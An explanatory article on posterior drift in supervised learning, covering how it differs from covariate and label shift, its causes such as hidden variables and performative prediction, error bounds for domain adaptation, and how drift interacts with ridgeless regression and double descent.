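# Posterior drift in supervised learning: how a changed relation between inputs and targets degrades fitted models

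## What is posterior drift, and how does it differ from other changes in data?

Posterior drift occurs when the relation between a predictive model's inputs and the outcome it predicts changes between fitting the model and using it. Suppose a bank fits a model of loan defaults to the records of past customers. Then a recession comes, and applicants with the same income, job and savings as before default twice as often. The applications look the same as before, but the model now predicts far too few defaults. This problem is most often called concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) describes concept drift as primarily a situation in online learning where the relation between the input data and the target variable changes over time.

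### The prediction problem

Supervised learning fits a rule that predicts an outcome Y from inputs X, using examples that contain both. In an example from Gama and colleagues, X is a set of sensor readings from a chemical plant at one moment, and Y is the true quality of the product at that moment, such as "good". The training data are past pairs of readings and quality. Later, the operator has only the readings and wants to know the quality. The distribution that produced the training data is the source distribution, and the one that produces the new cases is the target distribution.

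A loss function assigns a number to each error. For a numerical outcome, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome; for a yes/no outcome, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss on new data, so with the yes/no loss it is the probability of a wrong answer. Even the best possible predictor usually has some risk, because X rarely determines Y completely. A model's excess risk is its risk minus that minimum. Under squared loss, the best predictor is the regression function m(x), the mean of Y among cases with X = x. For a yes/no outcome, this mean is the probability of "yes", written η(x), and the best decision is "yes" wherever η(x) is above one half.

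Much of the theory concerns linear models, in which Y = x·β₀ + noise. Here β₀ is a list of p coefficients, one for each input, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². The squared length of β₀ is the signal strength S. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, S is the part of the outcome's variance that the inputs account for, and S/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. Ridge regression estimates β₀ from n observations by choosing the coefficients b that minimise

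(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·b)² + λ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and the analyst sets the penalty λ. A large λ gives an estimate close to zero with almost no variance, as Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, point out, and the price is bias.

Letting λ go to zero gives ridgeless regression. With fewer coefficients than observations, this is ordinary least squares. With more, many choices of b fit the training data perfectly, and the ridgeless solution is the shortest of them (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024, *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*). The complexity ratio c = p/n is below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second. With 200 observations, a model with 50 coefficients has c = 0.25, while one with 1,000 has c = 5 and is overparametrised. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026) use this ratio to measure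 complexity in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, their paper on forecasting stock returns.

### Three kinds of change

The joint distribution of inputs and outcome splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X).

Posterior drift is a change in P(Y|X). Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The joint distribution also factors as P(X|Y) P(Y), and label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same.

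Gama and colleagues illustrate all of these with a reader of online property news who wants an apartment. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, and articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the writing style, the inputs change but the same topics stay relevant. If a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, the share of relevant articles changes, which is label shift. Then the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. The mix and style of the articles stay the same, but the ones on holiday homes are now relevant. This is posterior drift, and it can't be detected from the articles alone.

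Covariate shift often arises from the way people collect data. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, gives the example of a disease classifier that researchers build on volunteers in a clinical study and doctors then use on the general public. The two groups differ, but presumably a patient with given characteristics has the same chance of disease in either. So the best prediction for that patient is also the same. A model can still do worse on the general public, if it fitted badly in the region where most of the new patients lie. (Where old and new inputs do not overlap at all, it is hard even to define whether the relation has changed.)

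Under posterior drift, the best prediction for a given input changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives a numerical example with a single input whose values cluster around −2 and 2. Before the change, the probability of "yes" rises from almost 0 at the lower cluster to almost 1 at the upper one. After the change, the inputs cluster in the same places, but the probability of "yes" peaks at an input of 0 and falls off symmetrically on both sides. The best predictions at −2 and 2, which used to be opposite, are now the same.

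Posterior drift can also leave the distribution of outcomes unchanged, in which case it can be detected only by looking at inputs and outcomes together. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives an example with two independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance one, whose coefficients change from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The inputs keep the same distribution, and so does the outcome, since its variance is 2² + 1² plus the noise variance both times. But the coefficient vector changes from β₀ to β₁, and the squared distance between them, the drift size d, is 1 + 1 = 2.

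### Why label shift also changes the posterior

The definitions make label shift look like a separate matter from posterior drift, but it is not. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(Y=1|X=1) = P(X=1|Y=1) P(Y=1) / P(X=1).

A medical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and negative for 90% of people who don't. At 10% prevalence, 100 people in every 1,000 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Another 90 of the 900 healthy people also test positive, so a positive result means a 50% chance of disease. At 50% prevalence, there are 450 true positives and 50 false positives, so a positive result on the same test means a 90% chance of disease.

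This kind of change is comparatively easy to repair because it depends only on the new prevalence, whereas other changes in P(Y|X) require estimating a whole unknown function. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard correction with Bayes' theorem, which needs only the new share of each class. It multiplies the old posterior odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. Here the old odds of disease after a positive test are 1 to 1 and the prevalence odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, so the new odds after a positive test are 9 to 1, or 90%. Scott adds that under label shift the new posterior is always an increasing function of the old one, so a ranking of patients by likelihood of illness remains valid even with uncorrected probabilities.

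The correction depends on knowing that the change was label shift, for which *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also lists the names "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift". The paper points out that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In the medical test example, suppose a clinic has no confirmed diagnoses for its new patients and sees only that the share of positive tests has risen from 18% to 50%. Its records fit both explanations, but a positive result now means a 90% chance of disease under label shift and still means 50% under covariate shift.

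### The names, and the strict and loose definitions

The word "posterior" is Bayesian. Scott treats the class Y as an unknown to be inferred from X, so the share of "yes" in the population is the prior probability and η(x) is the posterior. Scott applied "posterior drift" to a fairly narrow case, in which P(X) stays fixed and the source posterior is a strictly increasing function of the target one. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, dropped the requirement of an increasing function. Under their definition, which is the strict one, posterior drift happens when P(X) is the same under source and target and the regression functions differ. To prove their theorems, they also assume that the best yes/no decision at each x is the same under both distributions, which excludes the most damaging kinds of drift.

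Under the loose definition, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) may or may not change. Coqueret and Laguerre use the term this way. The strict definition is convenient for proofs because any loss of accuracy then has a single source. The loose definition is closer to practice, where P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together, as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning under Concept Drift*. Label shift fits only the loose definition. In the medical example, the share of positive tests, which is P(X), also changed.

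The other names are used inconsistently, and people in the field have long complained about it. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen labels for the general idea of changed data, among them "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining". They also found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of what nearly everyone else meant by it. They proposed "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution. Where the inputs cause the outcome, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, they defined "concept shift" as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. Where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, they defined it as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. Their concluding summary, however, describes label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) unchanged. This contradicts their formal definition,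 and the medical test shows that P(Y|X) changes too.

The convention did not become standard. Two years later Gama and colleagues divided concept drift into "real" drift, any change in P(Y|X) whether or not P(X) changes, and "virtual" drift, a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) alone. They recorded several incompatible earlier uses of "virtual", including one for changes that do move the decision boundary. Lu and colleagues then defined concept drift as any change in the joint distribution, because a growing number of publications already did. Under that definition, a method that detects "concept drift" may respond only to changes in P(X) and miss posterior drift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) uses "concept shift" both as another name for dataset shift as a whole and as the name of one of its three kinds.

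| Name for a change in the conditional distribution of Y | Used by | Must P(X) stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior drift (strict) | Cai and Wei | Yes |
| Posterior drift (loose) | Coqueret and Laguerre | No |
| Posterior shift | *Explanation Shift* | Yes, in its example |
| Concept shift | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Yes |
| Real concept drift | Gama and colleagues | No |
| Actual drift | Lu and colleagues | Yes |
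| Regression shift | Patil and colleagues | Yes |
| Model shift | Lei and colleagues | Not specified |

Lei and colleagues use "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y), not as a synonym for posterior drift. Regression shift, as Patil and colleagues define it, includes a change in the noise variance alone. Such a change alters P(Y|X) but not the regression function, so the best prediction under squared loss stays the same. The harmful cases are mostly those in which the regression function changes.

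### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Posterior drift can occur between two places, such as two states or two hospitals, as well as between two periods. Drift over time can take several forms, and Gama and colleagues give an example of each. The relation between a sensor's reading and quality can change suddenly, as when a plant replaces the sensor with one that has a different calibration. It can also pass through many intermediate stages, as when the old sensor slowly wears out. In what they call gradual drift, the old and new relations alternate for a while. For example, someone reading the news may lose interest in houses but keep going back to them before settling on holiday homes. Old relations can also return, as fashions do. A single outlier is not drift, and a model that adapts to it gets worse.

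The form of the change affects how useful old data are. After a sudden and permanent switch, earlier records describe a relation that no longer exists. If the old relation is likely to return, discarding its records is a mistake. Lu and colleagues note that research on recurring drift therefore aims to find the best-matching past relation quickly, whereas research on the other forms aims to keep the drop in accuracy small and recover quickly.

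### Changed rules and changed measurement

Some posterior drift comes from an explicit decision. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US food stamps. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so identical households in different states can get different answers. In credit scoring, a change in loan policy or a sudden turn in the economy also causes posterior drift, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*.

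The recording of outcomes can change as well. Cai and Wei mention crowdsourcing, where a large set of labels from casual workers goes together with a small set from experts. Here the damage can be milder than it looks. Suppose the workers get each label wrong with probability ν, below one half and regardless of the inputs. Scott writes the noisy posterior as

η_noisy(x) = (1 − ν) η(x) + ν (1 − η(x)).

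If each label is flipped with probability ν = 0.2, a case whose true probability of being positive is 0.9 is labelled positive in the noisy data with probability 0.74. Every probability moves towards one half by the same proportion, but none crosses it. A model that fits the noisy probabilities perfectly will therefore still make the right decisions at a threshold of one half, although its probabilities will be wrong.

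The way training data are selected can cause posterior drift even when nothing in the world has changed. A bank knows who repaid only among the applicants it accepted. If its loan officers also relied on impressions they didn't record, the accepted applicants were probably better risks than rejected applicants with identical files, so a model fitted to the accepted group will overestimate how likely the rejected applicants were to repay. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify this as selection that depends on both the inputs and the outcome, and note that it can produce covariate shift, label shift, concept shift, or a combination of them.

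### Hidden variables

Probably the most important cause is a variable that affects the outcome and is missing from the inputs. Let Y = 1 mean that a borrower repays, X = 1 that the borrower has a steady job, and H = 1 that the borrower has savings, which the bank never asks about. Among people with steady jobs, those with savings repay with probability 0.8 and those without repay with probability 0.2. These two numbers never change. What the bank can see is their average, weighted by how common savings are:

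P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8 · P(H=1|X=1) + 0.2 · P(H=0|X=1).

At first 75% of the people with steady jobs have savings, so the probability that one of them repays is 0.8 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.65. Later only 25% have savings, and the probability falls to 0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 · 0.75 = 0.35. The best decision changes from lending to refusing. If a bank keeps predicting repayment for everyone with a steady job, its error rate for this group rises from 35% to 65%.

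If the bank had asked about savings, it would have seen only covariate shift, with more applicants of one known type, fewer of the other, and the relation between inputs and target unchanged for each type. So whether a change is posterior drift depends on which inputs the model uses as well as on what changed in the world. According to Gama and colleagues, when the term "virtual drift" was introduced in 1993, it meant drift caused by an incomplete representation of the data, with no real change in the concept. The bank's problem is virtual drift by that definition but real drift by the modern one.

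Reddy and colleagues consider the general case, in which a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. A shift in that variable's distribution can produce covariate shift, label shift and posterior drift at the same time. The distribution of inputs and outcome given the hidden variable stays stable, but someone who cannot observe the variable cannot use this stability directly. They also show that pooling data from different environments can make matters worse. In their simulation, the outcome Y rises with the input X within every environment, yet a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards because the environments differ in the average of the hidden variable.

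Posterior drift is more common in some kinds of data than in others. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that tables of records about people or firms are prone to it because they lack relevant variables, while in image recognition the inputs change but the correct label for a given image mostly does not. For example, a row of census data omits some of the factors that determine a person's income, whereas a picture of a cat contains enough information to label it.

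Hidden variables also make some textbook examples of covariate shift doubtful. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* describes rising wages as a covariate shift that gradually makes an old model fail because it rates people by income. Rising wages change P(X), but if the model fails because a given income buys less than it used to, then P(Y|X) has changed too, with the price level as the hidden variable.

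### Opponents who adapt

Spammers, fraudsters and hackers have a reason to change the relation on purpose. Suppose 400 of 1,000 emails are spam, and a certain phrase occurs in 300 of the spam messages and in no legitimate ones. Of the 700 messages without the phrase, 100 (14%) are spam, so a filter can reasonably let all 700 through. Once the spammers learn to avoid the phrase, all 1,000 messages lack it, and the chance that a message without it is spam rises to 40%.

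The inputs have also shifted here, so this is posterior drift only in the loose sense. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warned in 2012 that an opponent may introduce any kind of shift, and they described cases in which both factors change as so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". That description is still fair if we make no assumptions about how the opponent will behave.

### Predictions that change what they predict

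Because spammers react to the filter, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts such attacks as performative prediction, which covers every case where deploying a model changes the distribution of the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would influence the economy and so invalidate itself. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Other predictions are self-negating, such as a report of light traffic that attracts drivers to the route.

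Not all of this is posterior drift in the strict sense, since people may respond by changing their inputs. It is posterior drift when the prediction affects the outcome while the inputs stay the same. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a bank's estimate of a client's creditworthiness determines the client's interest rate. A client with a bad score pays more interest and may default for that reason, even though the inputs haven't changed.

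*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too strong. When the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani took up Morgenstern's problem in 1954, they distinguished public predictions from private ones, and a prediction that nobody sees or acts on affects no one. However, organisations seldom pay for predictions they don't intend to act on.

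Grunberg and Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern. If the outcome is a continuous function of the published prediction, y = R(ŷ), with both between 0 and 1, then at least one prediction comes true after publication, because the graph of R must meet the diagonal y = ŷ. For example, if congestion on a route follows y = 0.9 − 0.5ŷ, a forecast of 0.6 produces congestion of 0.6.

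A natural way to find that forecast is to retrain, which here means publishing the last observed outcome as the next prediction. Starting from 0.2, the next forecasts are 0.8, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.575, and the distance to 0.6 halves each time. If drivers respond more strongly, say y = 1 − ŷ, a correct forecast still exists at 0.5, but retraining from 0.2 never reaches it because the forecasts alternate between 0.8 and 0.2.

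Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who founded the field in 2020, developed the general version for machine learning. In their framework, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, each choice of model parameters θ produces its own data distribution D(θ), and a model is judged by its risk on the distribution it produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in θ, with a threshold that depends on the shape of the loss function. For squared loss in the traffic example, the threshold is a slope of 1 or −1.

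A stable model is the best one for the data it generates. It need not be the best overall, because a different model would generate different data and might have a lower risk on them. The stable model's owner cannot see this from the data at hand, because the model will keep being optimal on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber.

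## Why does a changed relation make a fitted model less accurate?

Once training ends, a model gives the same prediction for the same input, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Its error on new cases depends on how far its predictions are from the new relation, so a model that fit the old relation perfectly will still be inaccurate if the two relations differ greatly.

### Noise, fitting error and drift

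Let m₀ be the regression function at training time, m₁ the one at the time of use, and f the fitted model. The error on a new case has two parts:

Y − f(X) = (Y − m₁(X)) + (m₁(X) − f(X)).

The first part has mean zero at every input, because m₁(x) is the mean of Y there. The second depends only on the input. So when we square the sum and average it, the product of the two parts drops out, and the target risk under squared error is

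E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m₁(X))²] + E[(m₁(X) − f(X))²].

The first term is the unavoidable noise, and the second is the excess risk. The old relation matters only because training pulled f towards it. To see how, write e = f − m₀ for the fitting error at each input and δ = m₁ − m₀ for the drift. Then

E[(m₁ − f)²] = E[e²] + E[δ²] − 2E[eδ].

All these averages run over the new inputs, so covariate shift alone can raise E[e²].

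If the model fitted the old relation perfectly, e is zero and drift raises the risk by exactly E[δ²]. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs of variance one, this increase equals the drift size d. In the earlier example, the coefficients changed from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so d = 2. If the noise variance is 1, the risk of a model with exactly the old coefficients rises from 1 to 3, and the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains falls from five sixths to a half.

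The cross term, −2E[eδ], can make drift harmless or helpful. Suppose the true mean is 10 and the model predicts 8, so the squared gap is 4. If the true mean falls to 7, the squared gap shrinks to 1. If it falls to 6, the squared gap is 4 again, and below 6 the drift does harm. Drift helps when 2E[eδ] is larger than E[δ²], which requires the model's errors to tend to be in the same direction as the later change in the relation.

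Ridge regression makes this less of a coincidence, because it shrinks predictions towards zero. With plenty of data, uncorrelated inputs of variance one and a penalty of λ = 0.25, the ridge model is f = 0.8·m₀. If the relation then weakens to b·m₀, any b between 0.6 and 1 leaves the model closer to the true relation than it was before. Random fitting errors don't have this effect, because averaged over all possible training samples they cancel out of the cross term, leaving only the model's systematic bias.

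### Lost predictability and correctable error

With a yes/no outcome, a change in the relation often leaves the best decision as it was. If the probability of "yes" at some input is now η₁(x), the answer "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − η₁(x) and the answer "no" with probability η₁(x). These differ by |2η₁(x) − 1|, which is the cost of giving the worse answer. A classifier h therefore has excess risk

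E[ |2η₁(X) − 1| · 1{h(X) ≠ h₁(X)} ],

where h₁ is the new best decision and 1{…} equals one where the two decisions differ and zero elsewhere. If h made the best decisions under the old relation, only the inputs at which η has crossed one half contribute.

Take a group of cases with identical inputs and η = 0.9, for which the model answers "yes":

| New η | Accuracy of "yes" | Best possible accuracy | Recoverable |
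|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no drift) | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

If a model keeps predicting "yes" while the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it loses 30 points of accuracy. Retraining on the same inputs cannot recover them, because the outcome has become harder to predict. At 0.4 the model has lost 50 points. Switching to "no" would recover 20 of them, and the other 30 are lost because the outcome is less predictable. At 0.1 the outcome is as predictable as it was at 0.9, so switching to "no" would recover the whole loss. Likewise, the bank that kept lending to people with steady jobs after their repayment rate fell from 65% to 35% could have recovered all 30 lost points by refusing them.

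Cai and Wei assume that drift leaves the best decision for each input unchanged. Drift can then change η, the probability of class 1 given the input, but never moves it across one half, so a classifier that was optimal before the drift is still optimal after it.

So a fall in accuracy, or the lack of one, does not prove whether refitting will help. Suppose two equally common types of applicant both repay with probability 0.7, and a bank lends to everyone. Then the probability rises to 1 for one type and falls to 0.4 for the other. Lending to everyone is still right 70% of the time, but a refitted model that refuses the second type would be right 80% of the time.

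### Accuracy and calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a probability of 0.7, 70% turn out to be "yes". If the bank's model gives every applicant 0.7, it is still calibrated after the change, although half its decisions could be better. Conversely, when η falls from 0.9 to 0.6, "yes" is still the best answer, but a model that keeps giving 0.9 is badly calibrated.

Poor calibration does harm when one kind of error is worse than the other. A lender who earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 40 on each default breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. At 0.9 a loan earns 5 on average, and at 0.6 it loses 10. This lender should stop lending at 0.6, even though repayment is still more likely than default. The table shows nothing recoverable at 0.6, which is true only if both errors are equally bad.

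### Bounds on the new error

These formulas contain m₁ or η₁, which are unknown until new outcomes arrive. Learning theorists have therefore looked for upper bounds on the target risk in terms of quantities that are easier to measure, or at least to make assumptions about.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved two such bounds for yes/no outcomes in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). In the first, the target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the input distributions, plus the average of |η₀ − η₁|, where η₀ and η₁ are the old and new probabilities of "yes". They average over either the old inputs or the new ones, whichever gives the smaller number. For the group whose η fell from 0.9 to 0.4, with unchanged inputs, the bound is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the model's new error. But the bound does not account for drift that helps the model. If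 a model had answered "no" for this group, its error would fall from 0.9 to 0.4, while its bound would be 1.4.

Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference between η₀ and η₁ to be small in practice. They were more worried about the input distance, which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their second and better-known bound replaces both terms:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D + λ + sampling error.

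Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target error rates. D is twice the largest gap between how often two models in the chosen class disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error achieved by any single model in the class, and h* is the model that achieves it. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. This rate is at most ½ D higher than their disagreement rate on the source, which is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

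If the inputs have not changed, D is zero and any posterior drift appears only in λ, which also includes noise. In the first row of the table nothing has changed, yet λ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the bound is 0.3 for a model whose error is 0.1. After the fall to 0.4, λ is 0.7 and the bound is 0.8, while the true error is 0.6.

Estimating λ requires new outcomes, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt an old classifier. In their experiments on Amazon reviews of different kinds of product, they treated λ as negligible. This is reasonable for product reviews, because a single classifier that gives weight to positive and negative words would probably work for both books and kitchenware. But treating λ as negligible amounts to assuming that there is no harmful posterior drift.

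Tian's lecture slides, *Lecture 2* (2024), give a related bound for a classifier fitted to old data. The classifier's error on new data exceeds that of the best classifier in its class by at most a sampling term, plus twice the average of |η₀ − η₁| (labelled "posterior drift"), plus twice a distance between the old and new input distributions (labelled "covariate shift"). More old data reduces only the sampling term.

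### How aligning the inputs can create drift

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restored the average of |η₀ − η₁| in place of λ and combined it with an input distance that depends on the model class. They were responding to popular methods that transform the old and new inputs until they look alike, then fit a classifier to the transformed old data. These methods make both the source error and the input distance small, and many researchers believed this was enough for accuracy on the new data.

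Their counterexample has a single input. The old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the outcome is "yes" above −1/2. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the outcome is "yes" below 3/2. One rule, "yes" between −1/2 and 3/2, is right for all of them. The transformation then shifts the old inputs up by 1 and the new ones down by 1. Both sets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the old "yes" cases are in the upper half and the new ones in the lower half. A classifier that is perfect on the transformed old data is therefore wrong on every transformed new case. The transformation has removed the covariate shift but introduced the worst possible posterior drift.

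Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this with real images of digits. As they trained a network to align two datasets, accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the old one kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences in how often each digit appears in the two datasets.

The counterexample also shows a weakness in their own bound. For the original, unshifted problem, they calculate a conditional term of 1/2 because they write the new relation as "yes" below 3/2, which makes every old input a "yes". If they had written it as "yes" between −1/2 and 3/2, the new data would have been exactly the same, but the term would have been zero.

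### Chen and Xia's definition for inputs that do not overlap

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this is a general problem. A distribution determines the conditional probability of "yes" only where it has inputs, so outside the old range η₀ can take any value without changing the old data. If some new inputs lie outside the old range, the average of |η₀ − η₁| over the new inputs is undefined. If some old inputs also lie outside the new range, the average over the old inputs is undefined too, and no amount of data can determine either average.

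Their solution is to compare each old input with new inputs near it. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. A coupling γ is a plan for the move, which pairs old inputs x₀ with new inputs x₁. Chen and Xia choose the plan γ* that minimises

E[distance(x₀, x₁)] + β·H(γ),

where H(γ) measures how far the plan is from pairing inputs at random. Any β above zero makes the best plan unique. The minimum is their measure of covariate shift, S_cov. Their measure of concept shift, S_cpt, is the average distance between the outcome distribution at x₀ and the one at its partner x₁. For yes/no outcomes this is the average of |η₀(x₀) − η₁(x₁)| over the pairs. When the inputs have not changed and β is zero, every input is its own partner, and S_cpt is the familiar average of |η₀ − η₁|.

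The resulting bound is

target risk ≤ source risk + L_h·L′·S_cov + L·S_cpt.

L_h is the largest change in the model's prediction per unit of change in the input. L′ is the corresponding limit on how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and L is the limit on how fast it changes with the outcome. Both are 1 for absolute error. The bound covers regression and multiclass classification, and it allows for noisy outcomes.

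However, S_cpt also reflects changes in the inputs. Suppose that every input rises by 1, and that Y = X both before and after. The paired inputs are then at least 1 apart on average, and so are their outcomes, so S_cpt is at least 1 even though there is no posterior drift.

Their algorithm, DataShifts, estimates both quantities from samples. In high dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart, which inflates any simple estimate of S_cov. DataShifts corrects for this by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between the halves, and subtracting the square of that distance from the squared distance between the old and new samples. To estimate S_cpt, it averages the difference between old and new outcomes over the paired cases.

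Noise biases this second estimate upwards, because two outcomes can differ even when they come from the same distribution. If η is 0.6 everywhere before and after, an old and a new outcome differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so DataShifts would report a shift of about 0.48 even though nothing had changed. Chen and Xia prove that the bias stays below a limit that grows with the noise, and they measured the bias in a simulation with a true shift of 1. For noise with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 10, the average bias was 0.14, 0.49 and 10.3. The method therefore works best when the inputs predict the outcome well.

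They tested the bound on three real tasks:

- **Enzyme stability.** The data came from a Kaggle contest and covered 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. A small neural network trained on 60 families predicted transition temperatures in each of the other 120. Overall, the bounds lay just above the actual errors.
- **ColoredMNIST.** This is a yes/no task on 70,000 images of handwritten digits whose colours shift between datasets. The bound followed the test error closely over the course of training, and two methods that align the inputs had both lower bounds and lower errors.
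- **PACS.** The task is to recognise objects in 9,991 images of different styles. The bound was looser here, though it still followed the trend of the test error within each run.

In a further test on synthetic data, where the true relations were known and Zhao and colleagues' bound could be computed, the new bound became tighter than theirs as the shifts grew.

Chen and Xia blame a large concept shift for the poor results of thousands of participants in the enzyme contest. They may be right, but noise and differences between the inputs also raise S_cpt, so the estimate alone does not show that concept shift was the cause. DataShifts also requires outcomes from the new distribution, and anyone who has those can measure the target risk directly by averaging the model's losses. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a rise in error than for predicting one.

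### How tight are the bounds?

Most bounds of this kind are too loose to serve as guarantees. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them and found that none of the original papers had computed its full bound. They then computed four bounds, two from the literature and two they had adapted themselves, for neural networks on digit images and chest X-rays. They built both tasks to have covariate shift, overlapping inputs and no posterior drift, which is about the easiest version of the problem. All four bounds still came out above 1, so they were useless as limits on an error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

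Much of the looseness in these bounds came from the limited sample rather than from the shift. The bounds include a penalty for how far training moves the network from a reference chosen beforehand, and this penalty is huge when the reference is randomly initialised. When Breitholtz and Johansson first trained the reference on a separate part of the data, some of the bounds fell well below 1.

A tighter bound needs a stronger assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. If the best critic they can train rarely disagrees with the model on the new inputs, they conclude that the model's error there is probably low. The method needs no labels for the new data, but it assumes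 that the true labels' disagreement with the model on the new data, minus their disagreement on the old data, is no larger than the same difference for the critic.

Across 11 image datasets, the bound held for about 99% of the shifts and differed from the true error by 0.15 on average. A stricter version held every time, with an average gap of 0.28. Four existing methods for predicting the error had smaller average gaps, from 0.07 to 0.11, but their predictions were too low for at least 70% of the shifts. These figures exclude networks trained to align old and new inputs, for which the first version of the bound held only 75% of the time. A poorly trained critic can also make the bound look better than it is. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that underestimating the possible disagreement gives a tighter bound that the true error may exceed.

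Posterior drift poses a more basic difficulty, because Rosenfeld and Garg assume that a single true labelling rule holds for both old and new data. If the relation changes while the inputs keep the same distribution, a critic that agrees with the model on the old inputs must also agree with it on the new ones. Their bound then stays close to the old error, however large the drift.

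## How does the damage depend on model complexity and signal strength?

Unlike these general bounds, exact formulas for linear regression show which models posterior drift damages most. The formulas hold in the limit where the number of coefficients p and the number of observations n both grow large while their ratio c = p/n stays fixed. In the simplest version, the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the model is ridgeless regression.

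### Double descent

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess risk when nothing changes after training:

σ²c/(1 − c) for c < 1,

σ²/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c)S for c > 1.

Below c = 1, all of the excess risk comes from noise in the training outcomes. With 200 observations, the excess risk is 0.11σ² for a model with 20 coefficients, σ² for one with 100, and 19σ² for one with 190. When there are almost as many coefficients as observations, some combinations of inputs barely vary in the training data, and least squares fits the noise by giving them very large coefficients. The formula goes to infinity at c = 1.

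Above c = 1, ridgeless regression gives the perfect fit with the shortest coefficient vector. The more coefficients there are, the more thinly the fit to the noise is spread across them, and the less the noise disturbs new predictions. With 400 coefficients the noise term is back down to σ², and with 2,000 it is σ²/9. Belkin and colleagues named this second fall in the error, beyond the peak at c = 1, "double descent" in 2018, after seeing it in neural networks and random forests. The formula shows no first descent because it assumes that the model already contains every relevant input. The first descent appears when each added input brings in some signal that the model lacked.

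The term (1 − 1/c)S comes from having too few observations. The n training inputs span only n directions in p-dimensional space, and the ridgeless estimate has no component outside them. Apart from noise, the estimate is the projection of β₀ onto those n directions. On average, this projection keeps a fraction n/p = 1/c of the squared length of β₀, so a model with c = 10 recovers only a tenth of the signal.

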